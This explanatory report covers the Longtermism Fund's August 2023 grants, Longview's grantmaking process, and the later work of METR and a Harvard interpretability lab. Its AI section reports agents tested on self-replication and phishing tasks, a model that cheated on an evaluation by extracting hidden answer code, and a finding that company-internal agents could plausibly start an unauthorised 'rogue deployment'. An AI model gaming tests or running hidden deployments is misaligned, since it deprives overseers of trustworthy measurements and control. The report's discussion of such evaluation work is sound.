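# The Longtermism Fund's August 2023 Grants Report

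## The fund, the report and the five grants

The Longtermism Fund was a charitable fund through which members of the public could pay for work on dangers to humanity as a whole, chiefly advanced artificial intelligence, pandemics and nuclear war. Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective giving, launched it in August 2022, and Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors, chose the grant recipients. In August 2023 the fund announced its second round of grants in a short report, Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023). The round consisted of five grants worth $562,000 in total.

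Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is among the most important moral tasks today. Most longtermists put preventing catastrophes first, because a disaster that ended humanity would also mean that no future generations would exist.

The fund aimed to reduce existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and catastrophic risks, which could kill vast numbers of people. It also aimed to promote longtermist ideas and put them into practice. All five August grants fall under the first aim.

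| Recipient | What the grant was for | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Testing whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks; mainly staff costs | $220,000 |
| Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Harvard University | AI interpretability research; mainly a computing cluster and junior researchers | $110,000 |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative, biosecurity programme (NTI bio) | A workshop and research agenda on discouraging states from building biological weapons | $100,000 |
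| Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | Part of the salary of a Director of Research and Administration | $80,000 |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Workshops and a report on how a conflict could escalate to nuclear war | $52,000 |
| **Total** | | **$562,000** |

Of the money, 59% went to AI, 32% to biosecurity and 9% to nuclear security. Interpretability is research into how the internal workings of a neural network produce its outputs. ARC Evals, then a project of the Alignment Research Center, ran dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do things that could cause catastrophic harm. Longview Philanthropy lists three other recipients from the fund in 2023, outside these five grants: FAR.AI, an AI safety research group; Blueprint Biosecurity; and a project at Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute.

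### Who did what

Donors gave through Giving What We Can's online platform, and Longview decided how to allocate the pooled money. Longview, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, already looked for projects that its wealthy clients might support, so the fund's grants came largely from research it was doing anyway.

Giving What We Can then wrote the report. Each entry describes the recipient in Giving What We Can's words, then quotes a sentence or two from Longview giving the reason for the grant and usually what the money would mainly fund. The report therefore contains only a very compressed version of Longview's reasoning, but Longview kept fuller internal notes. Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, later saw some of these notes. He wrote in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) that they almost always covered the case against a grant,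 which the public reports left out. He mostly blamed Giving What We Can for the omission.

Longview chose the grants and Giving What We Can wrote the report, but the two organisations were closely connected. By Townsend's account, Giving What We Can initiated the fund, asked Longview to run its grantmaking, wrote the text for its launch and recommended it to donors. Both organisations were also projects of a single legal entity, Effective Ventures. None of this was secret, and the August report identifies its author. But Giving What We Can had a stake in the fund's success, and its report ends with an appeal for donations.

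The report came out two months later than planned. Giving What We Can apologised and said this was partly due to delays in paying the grants. On the day of publication, all five recipients had passed due diligence, the checks a funder makes before paying out money, but the parties were still signing the final agreements. Giving What We Can also retracted a statement in its previous report that the first round's grants would go out in January 2023, a date it had never fully controlled.

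The August report describes intentions. It could hardly include results for grants that had not yet been paid out, but it could have included results from the first round and does not. In a comment on Giving What We Can's report on that round, one donor had hoped to see deeper reasoning and the outcomes of the grants the next year.

### Why a second fund

A public fund for longtermist giving, the Long-Term Future Fund, had existed since 2017 and was the most popular longtermist option among Giving What We Can's members. It was run by EA Funds, a grantmaking group within the effective altruism movement. When Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can announced the new fund, they praised the existing one and explained that it suited donors who knew the field well. The older fund made small and medium grants to individuals and young organisations, often to researchers at the start of their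 careers, and did not try to choose projects that the wider public would understand. The two organisations expected newer donors to prefer supporting larger organisations whose work needs less context.

A project is "legible" if a funder can make the case for its impact in public and donors can follow that case without specialist knowledge.

The two funds' grants also came to differ in size. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, or about $37,000 each. The Longtermism Fund's first four grants were not much larger, averaging $44,000, but its five August grants averaged $112,000.

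In the comments on the launch announcement, a reader objected to the fund's legibility bar, suspecting that the best opportunities might be too odd or too technical to explain to newcomers. Townsend, replying for Giving What We Can, said that Longview could refer a promising but obscure project to another funder, that some organisations would prefer a grant from a fund with many small donors, and that plenty of good work was legible enough. Townsend conceded that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants might be more cost-effective than a typical grant from the new fund, but dropped that view in November 2023 after studying both funds. According to the same exchange, EA Funds had also considered setting up a "Legible Longtermism Fund" but lacked the staff to do it.

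The reply about passing projects on seems right but incomplete. It depends on other funders having money to spare for obscure work, and it doesn't address the problem that organisations newcomers can easily understand are often easy for big funders to understand too. The biggest funder in this area in 2022 was Open Philanthropy, which GiveWell notes is now called Coefficient Giving.

If a research centre needs $1 million and Open Philanthropy is ready to pay all of it, a $100,000 grant from the Longtermism Fund may lead Open Philanthropy to give only $900,000 and spend the other $100,000 elsewhere. The centre would then have the same $1 million as without the grant, and the fund's donors would in effect have paid for whatever Open Philanthropy chose next. Grantmakers call what would have happened without a grant its counterfactual. Fungibility is the degree to which a grant leads other funders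 to give the same recipient less and use the money for something else. It is less of a concern when the recipient has a lot of room for more funding, meaning that it could use much more money well over the period than it has any prospect of getting.

In the launch announcement, Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can acknowledged that they expected major funders to respond this way "in many cases". They saw this as a benefit, since the freed-up money would go to other work on the same problems. They added that this argument holds only for donors who share those funders' values, and that others may prefer to give elsewhere. Someone who gave in 2023 because of the Harvard laboratory, for example, may therefore have been supporting the general judgement of Longview and Open Philanthropy more than the laboratory.

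### Growth, renaming and closure

Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* was about to appear, and the fund's founders thought longtermism would soon be much better known and that its new sympathisers would want somewhere to give. In the best case, they hoped the fund would grow as GiveWell had. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, by then directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The founders planned to make grants roughly every quarter.

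The fund grew quickly at first, raising over $175,000 from 295 donors by December 2022. Giving What We Can reported that the fund's grants that month were $70,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, $60,000 to SecureBio for work on extreme biological risks, $30,000 to the General Longtermism Team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and $15,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks for its nuclear weapons policy work. By then, the plan was to publish a report every six months.

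Eight months later, the fund had raised a total of over $750,000 from 598 donors. The number of donors had doubled and the amount raised had more than quadrupled. The two grant rounds totaled $737,000, so the fund was giving away nearly everything it took in.

In November 2023 Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund. It had begun to evaluate the grantmakers whose funds it recommended, including Longview, and writing publicity for a fund it was evaluating was a conflict of interest. It made the decision partway through the evaluation, which ended in a recommendation to donors. Longview took full ownership and the Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Past donors were told on 28 November. According to Townsend, the change made no material difference to the grantmaking. The main effect was that Longview would publish its own reports from then on.

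The grants shifted over the next two years. The August 2023 round went to three fields, and no recipient got as much as half of the money. In 2024, Longview Philanthropy gave $733,000, over half of that year's money, to six civil society organisations in Europe that were helping to draft the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The 2025 grants went mainly to AI policy and research.

Income also kept rising. In *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, Longview Philanthropy (2025) reported $1.5 million from 2,171 donors for the year. The donor count may well be a running total rather than the number who gave in 2025, because Longview's closing statement the following year gave "more than 2,000" donors for the fund's whole life.

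Longview closed the fund in 2026, after it had granted more than $3.5 million. The August 2023 round made up a little under a sixth of that. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the reason was that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained time and attention, whereas "Longview’s comparative advantage lies in advising major donors". The sums make this easy to believe. Longview directed over $50 million in 2025, and the public fund's $1.5 million would be about 3% of that. That money came from a couple of thousand people, who all needed a public account of where it had gone.

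Donations already in transit that reached Giving What We Can by 30 September 2026 were to go into a last round of grants. Longview said it planned to publish a final grant report later that year.

The older Long-Term Future Fund closed in the same year. Its managers announced in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back, and a new team now runs a Transformative AI Fund with a similar but narrower scope. Longview has pointed its former donors to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, while noting that it has not evaluated that fund in depth. Since 2023 the Risks and Resilience Fund had divided its money between the two funds that have just closed. According to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators in 2026, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available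 and ready for assessment. At least part of what donors give from October onwards will be held until a fuller set of evaluations in early 2027.

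## How Longview chose and sized the grants

Organisations could not apply to the Longtermism Fund for money, and Longview looked for candidates itself. At the launch, Townsend told a reader that the fund would not take applications for now and would review this within a year. According to Giving What We Can's report on the first round, Longview did general research for all its donors, which took thousands of hours a year, and then chose from the resulting projects those that suited the fund. The August 2023 round followed the same process.

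The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, took applications. Its former chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that switching from three fixed rounds a year to rolling applications had probably increased the fund's impact a good deal, because it brought in projects that other funders never saw. A fund without applications depends on what its staff and their contacts already know. Longview's network seems to have been large. Townsend saw its full list of advisers in 2023 and was surprised by how many there were and how actively Longview used them.

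### From longlist to recommendation

Longview Philanthropy's web page *Grantmaking* gives the fullest public account of the procedure, but its current text dates from 2026. Townsend's November 2023 evaluation confirms that much of the same procedure was in place at the time of this round.

Longview first picks fields by looking for problems that would matter enormously if solved, that allow quick progress and that others neglect. Its researchers and outside experts then draw up a longlist of projects, and staff investigate the most promising ones further. Townsend confirms that Longview makes a longlist and filters it, and he thought this was good practice. But he saw only one case in which Longview had thoroughly investigated a project and then not funded it, so he could say little about how it turned projects down.

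Longview investigates a grant in two stages. In the first, staff ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, which premises the case for it depends on and what would happen without Longview's money. They assess how competent the key people are, how cost-effective the grant might be and how well similar work has done before. They also ask why the grant might fail and what harm it could do. In the second stage, they resolve any remaining questions, settle the budget and write down concrete predictions about the grant's effects.

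Townsend read a selection of these investigations and could usually follow the reasoning from the grant to its intended effect. But the predictions were optional in 2023, and Longview told him it checked them only when it renewed a grant. He checked one set himself, for an older grant from outside the fund, and found that the recipient had done at least as well as Longview predicted.

Longview recommends a grant only if at least two staff members regard the opportunity as exceptional. Townsend does not mention this rule, but it probably applied in August 2023, because an older version of Longview Philanthropy's web page *Our Grantmaking Principles* already contains it. The rule is a modest safeguard, since two colleagues who rely on the same advisers can easily make the same mistake. When Longview advises a wealthy client, the client still has to agree to the grant, but for the fund, Longview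 also made the final decision.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere had raised a related worry in 2022, in the comments on the launch announcement, *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Sim and Kit, 2022). He wrote that none of the fund's managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity, and that AI grants are hard to judge. Townsend replied that in those fields the fund would rely heavily on experts, including those at Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder. The Future Fund stopped operating that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Over 90% of the August 2023 money went to AI and biosecurity, so the quality of the outside advice mattered a lot. Townsend's later evaluation is fairly reassuring, because advisers had argued for and against many of the grants directly, and Longview's staff could generally discuss the technical details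 with them.

### The legibility test

Longview then had to pick projects that suited a public fund. A recipient needed a case that most interested donors would understand, a reason to prefer money from many donors over money from one, or both. An organisation that promotes longtermist ideas to the public, for example, might do better with broad support. Giving What We Can does not say that any of the five August recipients would benefit from having many donors, so Longview seems to have relied on the first criterion in this round.

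Sempere objected that the best projects might fall below the legibility bar, and others besides Townsend replied in the comments on Townsend and colleagues' announcement. Linch Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund was the first to suggest passing obscure projects on to other funders, which Sempere called a good point. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds, who had helped to plan the new fund, added that obscure projects could already get money from the Long-Term Future Fund and from a regranting programme at FTX, though he admitted that he was probably biased. The FTX programme was gone three months later, so obscure projects had fewer possible funders than Parikh had assumed.

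Longview had another way to fund riskier or confidential projects. It explained in 2025 that its private funds, for people giving over $100,000, could support them because those funds reported only to their donors. There is also some evidence for Sempere's side. The former chair of the Long-Term Future Fund believed that dropping mandatory public reporting had given that fund access to better grants. If so, a fund that must explain every grant in public will miss some good projects that avoid funders who insist on publicity.

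### The spread across causes

Longview also deliberately divided the money between fields. AI received 58.7% of the August round, biosecurity 32.0% and nuclear security 9.3%. In the first round, AI had received 40%, biosecurity 34%, nuclear security 9% and Rethink Priorities' general longtermist research 17%. The shares for biosecurity and nuclear security stayed nearly the same, while AI's share grew by about the amount that had gone to general research.

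Giving What We Can had explained the policy in December 2022. Even expert grantmakers were very unsure which risk an extra dollar would reduce most. The fund wanted its first grants to show donors a range of approaches and give them an idea of how it might divide money in future. It expected to keep funding a variety of fields unless one proved persistently and notably more cost-effective than the rest, in which case cost-effectiveness would probably outweigh variety.

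Uncertainty about which cause is best gives Longview Philanthropy less reason to spread its grants across causes than it may seem. Longview describes itself as risk-neutral, meaning that it aims for the best result on average and accepts that some grants will fail. A risk-neutral funder that is unsure whether AI or nuclear war is the better cause should still give the next dollar to the one it estimates is better. $562,000 is too little to use up the good opportunities in any of these fields. Spreading the money makes more sense if the estimates are nearly equal, or if each project can use only a limited amount.

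The spread also makes sense as a way to attract donors who disagree about which risk is worst. Townsend counted it in the fund's favour because he wanted a default option for people with varied views. He warned that the fund was a poorer fit for anyone with a firm view about one field.

### Setting the amounts

According to Giving What We Can's donation page for the fund, grant sizes depended on how much money the fund had and on the recipients' overall needs. In the first round, Giving What We Can based the amounts on the donations received by the day of the report. The August grants also used nearly all of the fund's money.

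It is harder to tell how Longview decided to divide that total. The recipients' needs differed widely. ARC Evals sought millions of dollars over 18 months, so $220,000 could cover about a tenth of that at most, while the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics needed help with one salary. Giving What We Can published no calculation for any of the five amounts. Townsend found that Longview's internal notes varied in how thoroughly they covered grant size. For one of the fund's grants, Longview had considered the size with some care, planned a follow-up and made some of the funding conditional on first-year performance. For at least one other Longview grant, it had hardly discussed the size.

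Longview staff ranked the candidates roughly and informally, then funded the projects at the top. They also considered saving the money for later or passing an opportunity to another funder. Longview had no fixed metric for how much good a grant would do and no minimum standard that every project had to reach (a "funding bar"). Several other grantmakers that Giving What We Can examined, including the Long-Term Future Fund, used such systems.

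Longview argued that a metric and a bar take a lot of work to build, and that staff would have to keep revising the bar as their reserves and expectations of future opportunities changed. Staff could spend that time finding and investigating grants instead. Longview made few enough grants to keep their relative merits in mind, and said it would reconsider if the number grew. Townsend had raised the matter as a possible weakness but was persuaded that Longview might be right.

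This is a reasonable defence for a fund that made nine grants in its first year, but it works better within a field than between fields. Someone who knows biosecurity well can probably rank two biosecurity projects without a formula. Ranking a computing cluster at Harvard against workshops on nuclear escalation requires judging how much each reduces the chance of catastrophe, and outsiders have no numbers to dispute if the ranking is informal.

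### Checks and payment

After Longview chooses a grant, it checks the recipient's governance, whether it is registered with the relevant regulator and whether any major organisational changes are coming. Sometimes the recipient also checks the funder. The two then sign an agreement. Once the money arrives, the recipient confirms receipt and promises to answer follow-up questions. Longview says its staff then check in regularly, asking how the grant has done against their expectations and whether they would make it again.

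These checks caused the trouble with dates, because Giving What We Can had announced the first round's grants before the checks were finished. For the August round, it held the report back until the grants were further along. The two-month delay it apologized for was therefore partly its own choice, and probably a sensible one. On 13 August a commenter on the old launch announcement asked when the next round would come, and Townsend promised a report the following week.

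### What a donation changed

If the fund divided a $1,000 donation in the proportions of the August round, about $391 would go to ARC Evals, $196 to the Harvard laboratory, $178 to NTI bio, $142 to the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics and $93 to the Carnegie Endowment.

If another funder reacts by giving ARC Evals $391 less, ARC Evals has the same budget it would have had without the donation. The effect of the $391 then depends on what the other funder does with the money it saved. The remaining $609 still goes where the donor expected, provided that nobody cuts back there too.

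If the other funder withdraws a fraction *d* of the $391, and a dollar in its next project does *v* times as much good as a dollar at ARC Evals, the donation is worth as much as adding 391 × (1 − *d* + *dv*) dollars to ARC Evals' budget. If the funder withdraws everything and its next project is 80% as good, the donation is worth about $313, a loss of $78. If it withdraws only half, at the same 80%, the loss is $39. If its next project is better than ARC Evals, withdrawing any of the money makes the donation worth more than $391.

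Nobody has published either number for these grants, but there is some evidence that *d* was well above zero. Townsend wrote that the fund often supported projects that other funders, sometimes Longview's own clients, would otherwise have funded. He thought a donation to the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support a project that would otherwise go unfunded.

Longview Philanthropy's 2024 report also marks the Harvard, ARC Evals and Carnegie projects as having received additional money, on Longview's recommendation, from one of its partners or from its separate Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. It does not mark the two biosecurity grants this way. Longview therefore found other money for the projects that received 68% of the August round, and displacement is easy when such sources are available. Co-funding does not prove displacement, though, since a partner may have added money because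 the fund could not cover the need.

In the launch announcement, the fund's founders, Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can, gave several replies to this worry besides the argument that freed-up money would do good elsewhere. They suggested that the fund might later grow large enough to do its own research and find projects nobody else would support. They expected many organisations to prefer a large pool of individual donors to a single foundation, so individuals could support those organisations and leave more specialised work to the big funders. They also argued that extra money lets funders lower their standards a little and support more good projects, and gave the example of the Future Fund, which had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round.

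The point about extra money is right in principle, since displacement only moves money elsewhere. The 4% acceptance rate adds less than it seems to, because a low rate can also mean that most of the applications were weak. The August 2023 grants still came out of Longview's general work rather than separate research. By 2024, Longview was describing the fund's aim as filling gaps that other donors could not or would not fill, which addresses the problem more directly.

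Dividing the work between individuals and large funders is also relevant to Sempere's objection. If the public pays for projects that are easy to explain, and large funders move the money they save to obscure ones, requiring the fund's grants to be easy to explain does little harm. This works only if the grants replace money that large funders would otherwise have given to the same projects. If they don't, donors add money to the projects they read about, and the obscure projects get nothing from them.

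Open Philanthropy, the large funder in question, had close ties to Longview. Its *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* records that in April 2022 it recommended $500,000 over two years to support the nuclear grantmaking of Longview's Carl Robichaud. *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* lists four further grants, which put about $4.0 million towards Longview's operating costs. Such ties make coordination easier and suggest that the two organisations had similar ideas about what is worth funding, which is a drawback for donors who hoped the fund would offer a second opinion. The fund's donation page sensibly suggests that donors look through Open Philanthropy's grants to see whether they share its values. Donors cannot do the same for all of Longview's other work, because many of its recommendations are not public.

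### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Townsend's evaluation is the best evidence on whether Longview followed its own procedure. He and a colleague had partial access to private material on all the fund's grants. For several grants they could read almost the whole case, and for the others only what Longview had told donors. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, along with internal process documents. Longview had anonymised some key points in the files they read.

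Townsend estimates that the researchers had only about 10 researcher-days for each organisation, or two people for one working week, and planning and correspondence took up much of that. Neither researcher had deep expertise in catastrophic risks. Townsend also disclosed at the start conflicts of interest from Giving What We Can's ties to Longview and the fund.

Townsend found Longview's processes solid, saw them generally working as intended and judged the grants plausibly very cost-effective. He thought Longview's processes were better than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund for an additional dollar. Giving What We Can recommended both funds to donors, partly because Townsend knew of no clearly better option. He had not yet examined the similar fund run by Founders Pledge, another adviser to donors.

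Townsend described one of the fund's grants without naming the recipient. Another funder had referred it to Longview, which then consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and the previous funder, and checked references for the people involved. Townsend looked for gaps in the reasoning and found no significant ones, which is good evidence that Longview was careful. It is much weaker evidence that Longview was right, because the grant was in a technical area he did not know and he had to take most of the key premises on trust.

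Some of the other investigations had no forecasts, and the amount of written reasoning varied a lot, though Townsend could not tell how much of this was due to what Longview had chosen to share. Larger grants tended to have more reasoning, which is a sensible use of limited staff time.

Townsend's sharpest criticism was that his own organisation's public reports were one-sided. On its web page, Longview promises wealthy clients a written report with the best case against a grant, numerical predictions and a plan for tracking progress, while the fund's donors got a few paragraphs praising the grants. Townsend thought the Long-Term Future Fund published less overall but was more even-handed in what it published. When the evaluation came out, a reader asked whether Longview could share more of its reasoning without much extra work, since its internal process seemed solid.

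*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed another evaluation of the fund among Giving What We Can's next priorities, but Longview closed the fund the following year.

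## The two AI grants: reasons and results

The Longtermism Fund's August 2023 grants included $330,000 for AI, two thirds of which went to ARC Evals. Both AI grants funded research on AI systems, which can make a system safe only if someone acts on the findings.

### ARC Evals: the case for the grant

Giving What We Can described ARC Evals as contributing to a two-step approach to AI governance. The first step, before releasing a large new system, is to test whether it is capable of potentially catastrophic activities. If it is, the second is to require strong guarantees that it will not carry them out. ARC Evals worked mainly on the first step.

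This order is appealing because guarantees about behaviour are hard to give, and a system that cannot do the dangerous thing doesn't need one. But this only works if failing the test is good evidence that the system lacks the ability. A test that misses a dangerous ability is worse than no test, because the developer can then skip step two.

Longview gave two reasons for the $220,000 grant: ARC Evals had a strong plan for contributing to AI governance, and its early progress was promising. The money would go mainly to staff, and possibly to computation if ARC Evals raised enough elsewhere. As evidence of progress, Giving What We Can pointed to partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic that let ARC Evals test GPT-4 and Claude before their release. That access was impressive for a new organisation and shows that two companies trusted the team, but it doesn't show whether the tests were good.

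### What the early tests could and could not rule out

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) is ARC Evals' full account of this kind of testing. It examines "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning an AI system's ability to make money, buy computing power with it, install and improve copies of itself, and change its approach when a strategy fails.

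They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 (one a pre-release version) and one on Claude. In each agent, a program sends the language model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes its next action, and the program carries it out on a virtual machine and adds the result to the next prompt. This repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to stealing a student's login details by email. The student had agreed to take part, and staff intercepted the emails.

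The researchers chose tasks that were easier than replicating in the wild. They were fairly confident that a system able to replicate would solve most or all of the 12 tasks, so widespread failure would suggest that a system lacked that ability. The agents completed only the easiest ones. In the phishing task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions but researched the wrong person, someone with the same name as the target, and based its email on that person's interests. Staff had to override ten refusals because they wanted to measure the model's capabilities rather than its tendency to refuse.

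Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt on their own. They limited this conclusion to the four agents they tested, because someone else could get more out of the same models by training them further, writing a better program around them or giving them better tools. They also did not think the tests gave good assurance about the next generation of models, such as ones with 100 times the effective computing power, unless developers ran more tests during training.

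The grant report mentioned none of these limits. Its description of the partnerships was accurate, but a donor could easily have concluded from it that ARC Evals had shown GPT-4 and Claude to be safe.

### What $220,000 could buy

The $220,000 grant would cover 11% of what ARC Evals needed for the following 18 months if its budget was $2 million, or 4.4% if it was $5 million. At an even rate of spending, it would fund the organisation for about two months on the smaller budget and a little over three weeks on the larger.

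The grant paid for part of everything ARC Evals did until about February 2025, so it makes little sense to look for a single thing it produced. Longview Philanthropy later summed up the result as "Automated AI evaluations". That is a real change from 2023, when a person had to grade every run, but donors can't tell from the summary how much of the change their money paid for.

METR's *Updates*, a dated list of the organisation's publications, records some of what it did in this period. In September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would leave the Alignment Research Center, and on 4 December it announced its new name, METR, as it became a separate nonprofit. That month it also offered rewards for new tasks on which to test AI agents. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, no report on a particular model came out between March 2023 and August 2024, when METR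 published one on GPT-4o. Reports on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed that autumn. After a year, a donor would have seen a new organisation and a lot of preparation, but hardly any new tests of the sort the grant report had praised.

The most influential work of those 18 months may have been on the second step. In September 2023 ARC Evals set out the basic components of "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer commits to safeguards that depend on what its models prove able to do. By February 2025, METR could list eight companies with published safety policies for their most advanced models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR now says that many developers have adopted policies built on its idea. But ARC Evals published the idea only about a month after the grant report, when Longview's money had either just arrived or not arrived yet. The work is therefore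 good evidence that Longview picked a capable team, but poor evidence of what the $220,000 did.

METR later raised much larger sums. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* reports that the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million in 2024 for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, or 77 times the Longtermism Fund's grant. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in further commitments from the previous six months.

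The small early grant may have made the large later ones possible. An organisation that runs short of money in its first year may lose the staff who would have impressed bigger funders, so early money can matter more than its share of the budget suggests. METR names Longview's pooled funds among its supporters, but Longview also found money for METR from other sources, and nobody has shown that METR would have shrunk without this grant.

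A better argument for METR having many donors is that it judges AI companies and so needs to get its money from elsewhere. It accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses free model access and computing credits that the companies provide.

### METR's evaluations in 2025 and 2026

METR published nine reports on particular models in 2025. It partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic on six reports about their models, and produced three about the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement.

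METR's best-known measure from these years is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a human. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

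This doesn't mean that GPT-5 could work alone for that long, or that it had a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and the human times come from people new to the problem.

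The measure soon ran into trouble, because METR did not have enough long tasks. By May 2026 it was warning that any result above 16 hours was unreliable. Then METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

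| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard them | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, but this conclusion relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published text. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

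METR had a similar problem when it measured how much AI speeds up programmers. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, newer data pointed to a real speed-up. By then some developers were declining to take part or withholding the tasks they expected AI to help with most, so the newer data probably understated the gain.

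METR was meanwhile moving away from the approach the grant report had described. In January 2025 it argued that testing models before public release was inadequate for managing the risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. Its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, therefore examined companies instead of single releases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

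METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. This finding is much more worrying than the results of the 2023 tests, which addressed a similar concern. METR has also tested companies' systems for monitoring their own AI agents and found weaknesses in them.

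In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

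Longview's choice looks good because the organisation it backed early became a leading outside evaluator and publicly changed its mind when its first approach proved too narrow. But most of this work began after the 18 months that the August 2023 grant helped to fund.

### Harvard: looking inside the network

Longview recommended the $110,000 grant to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas because other researchers had given their earlier work excellent reviews. According to Giving What We Can's page on the grant, Longview also met the two to discuss their plans and considered how likely those plans were to advance the kind of interpretability that might reduce catastrophic risk.

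Wattenberg and Viégas planned to look for models of the world inside neural networks. For example, a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello can develop an internal representation of the board without ever being shown one. If researchers can find such a representation, they can check what information the network is using without relying on its written output. Wattenberg and Viégas also planned to build tools for other researchers, continuing earlier work on displaying how a language model weighs different parts of a text.

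Their most ambitious hope was a dashboard showing what an AI system believes about its user and itself. Giving What We Can suggested that progress towards this might help developers detect deception, or perhaps even learn a system's goals. It added that the feasibility of this remained to be seen. Its short entry in the August report included nothing as cautious.

Most of the money was for a computing cluster and for graduate students or possibly postdoctoral researchers. ARC Evals could test GPT-4 by sending it text and reading the replies, but researchers studying a network's internal activity generally have to run the network on machines they control. Large models need a lot of hardware, and students have to run the experiments.

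The grant page cited OpenAI's work on GPT-2, an older language model, to show how little anyone understood about how such models work. OpenAI had found reasonably clear explanations for only about 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons, or 0.3%. Giving What We Can attributed this largely to superposition, in which a single neuron helps to represent several concepts. Wattenberg had been a key contributor to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a foundational project on the subject.

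The figure is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI had another model, GPT-4, write a short explanation of each neuron and then scored the explanations automatically. An explanation could get a low score because the neuron responded to unrelated concepts, or because GPT-4 had described it badly.

This does little to weaken the case for the grant. Wattenberg and Viégas were looking for representations of things such as a game board or the user. These representations can involve many neurons at once, and the plan did not depend on single neurons being impossible to interpret.

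### What followed at Harvard

In its one-line summary of the result, Longview says that the laboratory investigated the beliefs and guardrails of large language models. The clearest match with the original plan is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), by Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and colleagues, including Wattenberg and Viégas. They found that they could read an open model's assumptions about a user's age, gender, education and social class from its internal activity. They then built a dashboard that displayed these assumptions during a conversation and let the user change them. People who tried it liked seeing the assumptions, and it helped them notice biased answers.

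So part of what the grant page had called a dream existed as a prototype within a year. This was the easier part, because researchers can check a model's guess about someone's age against the truth, but they have no agreed way to check a reading of a model's goals or its intention to deceive.

It is hard to say how much of this Longview caused, because in January 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million over two years for the same two professors. That grant was to study how far language models have developed internal models of the user and of themselves, which is the same idea as the dashboard. Longview's grant made up about 10% of the two combined.

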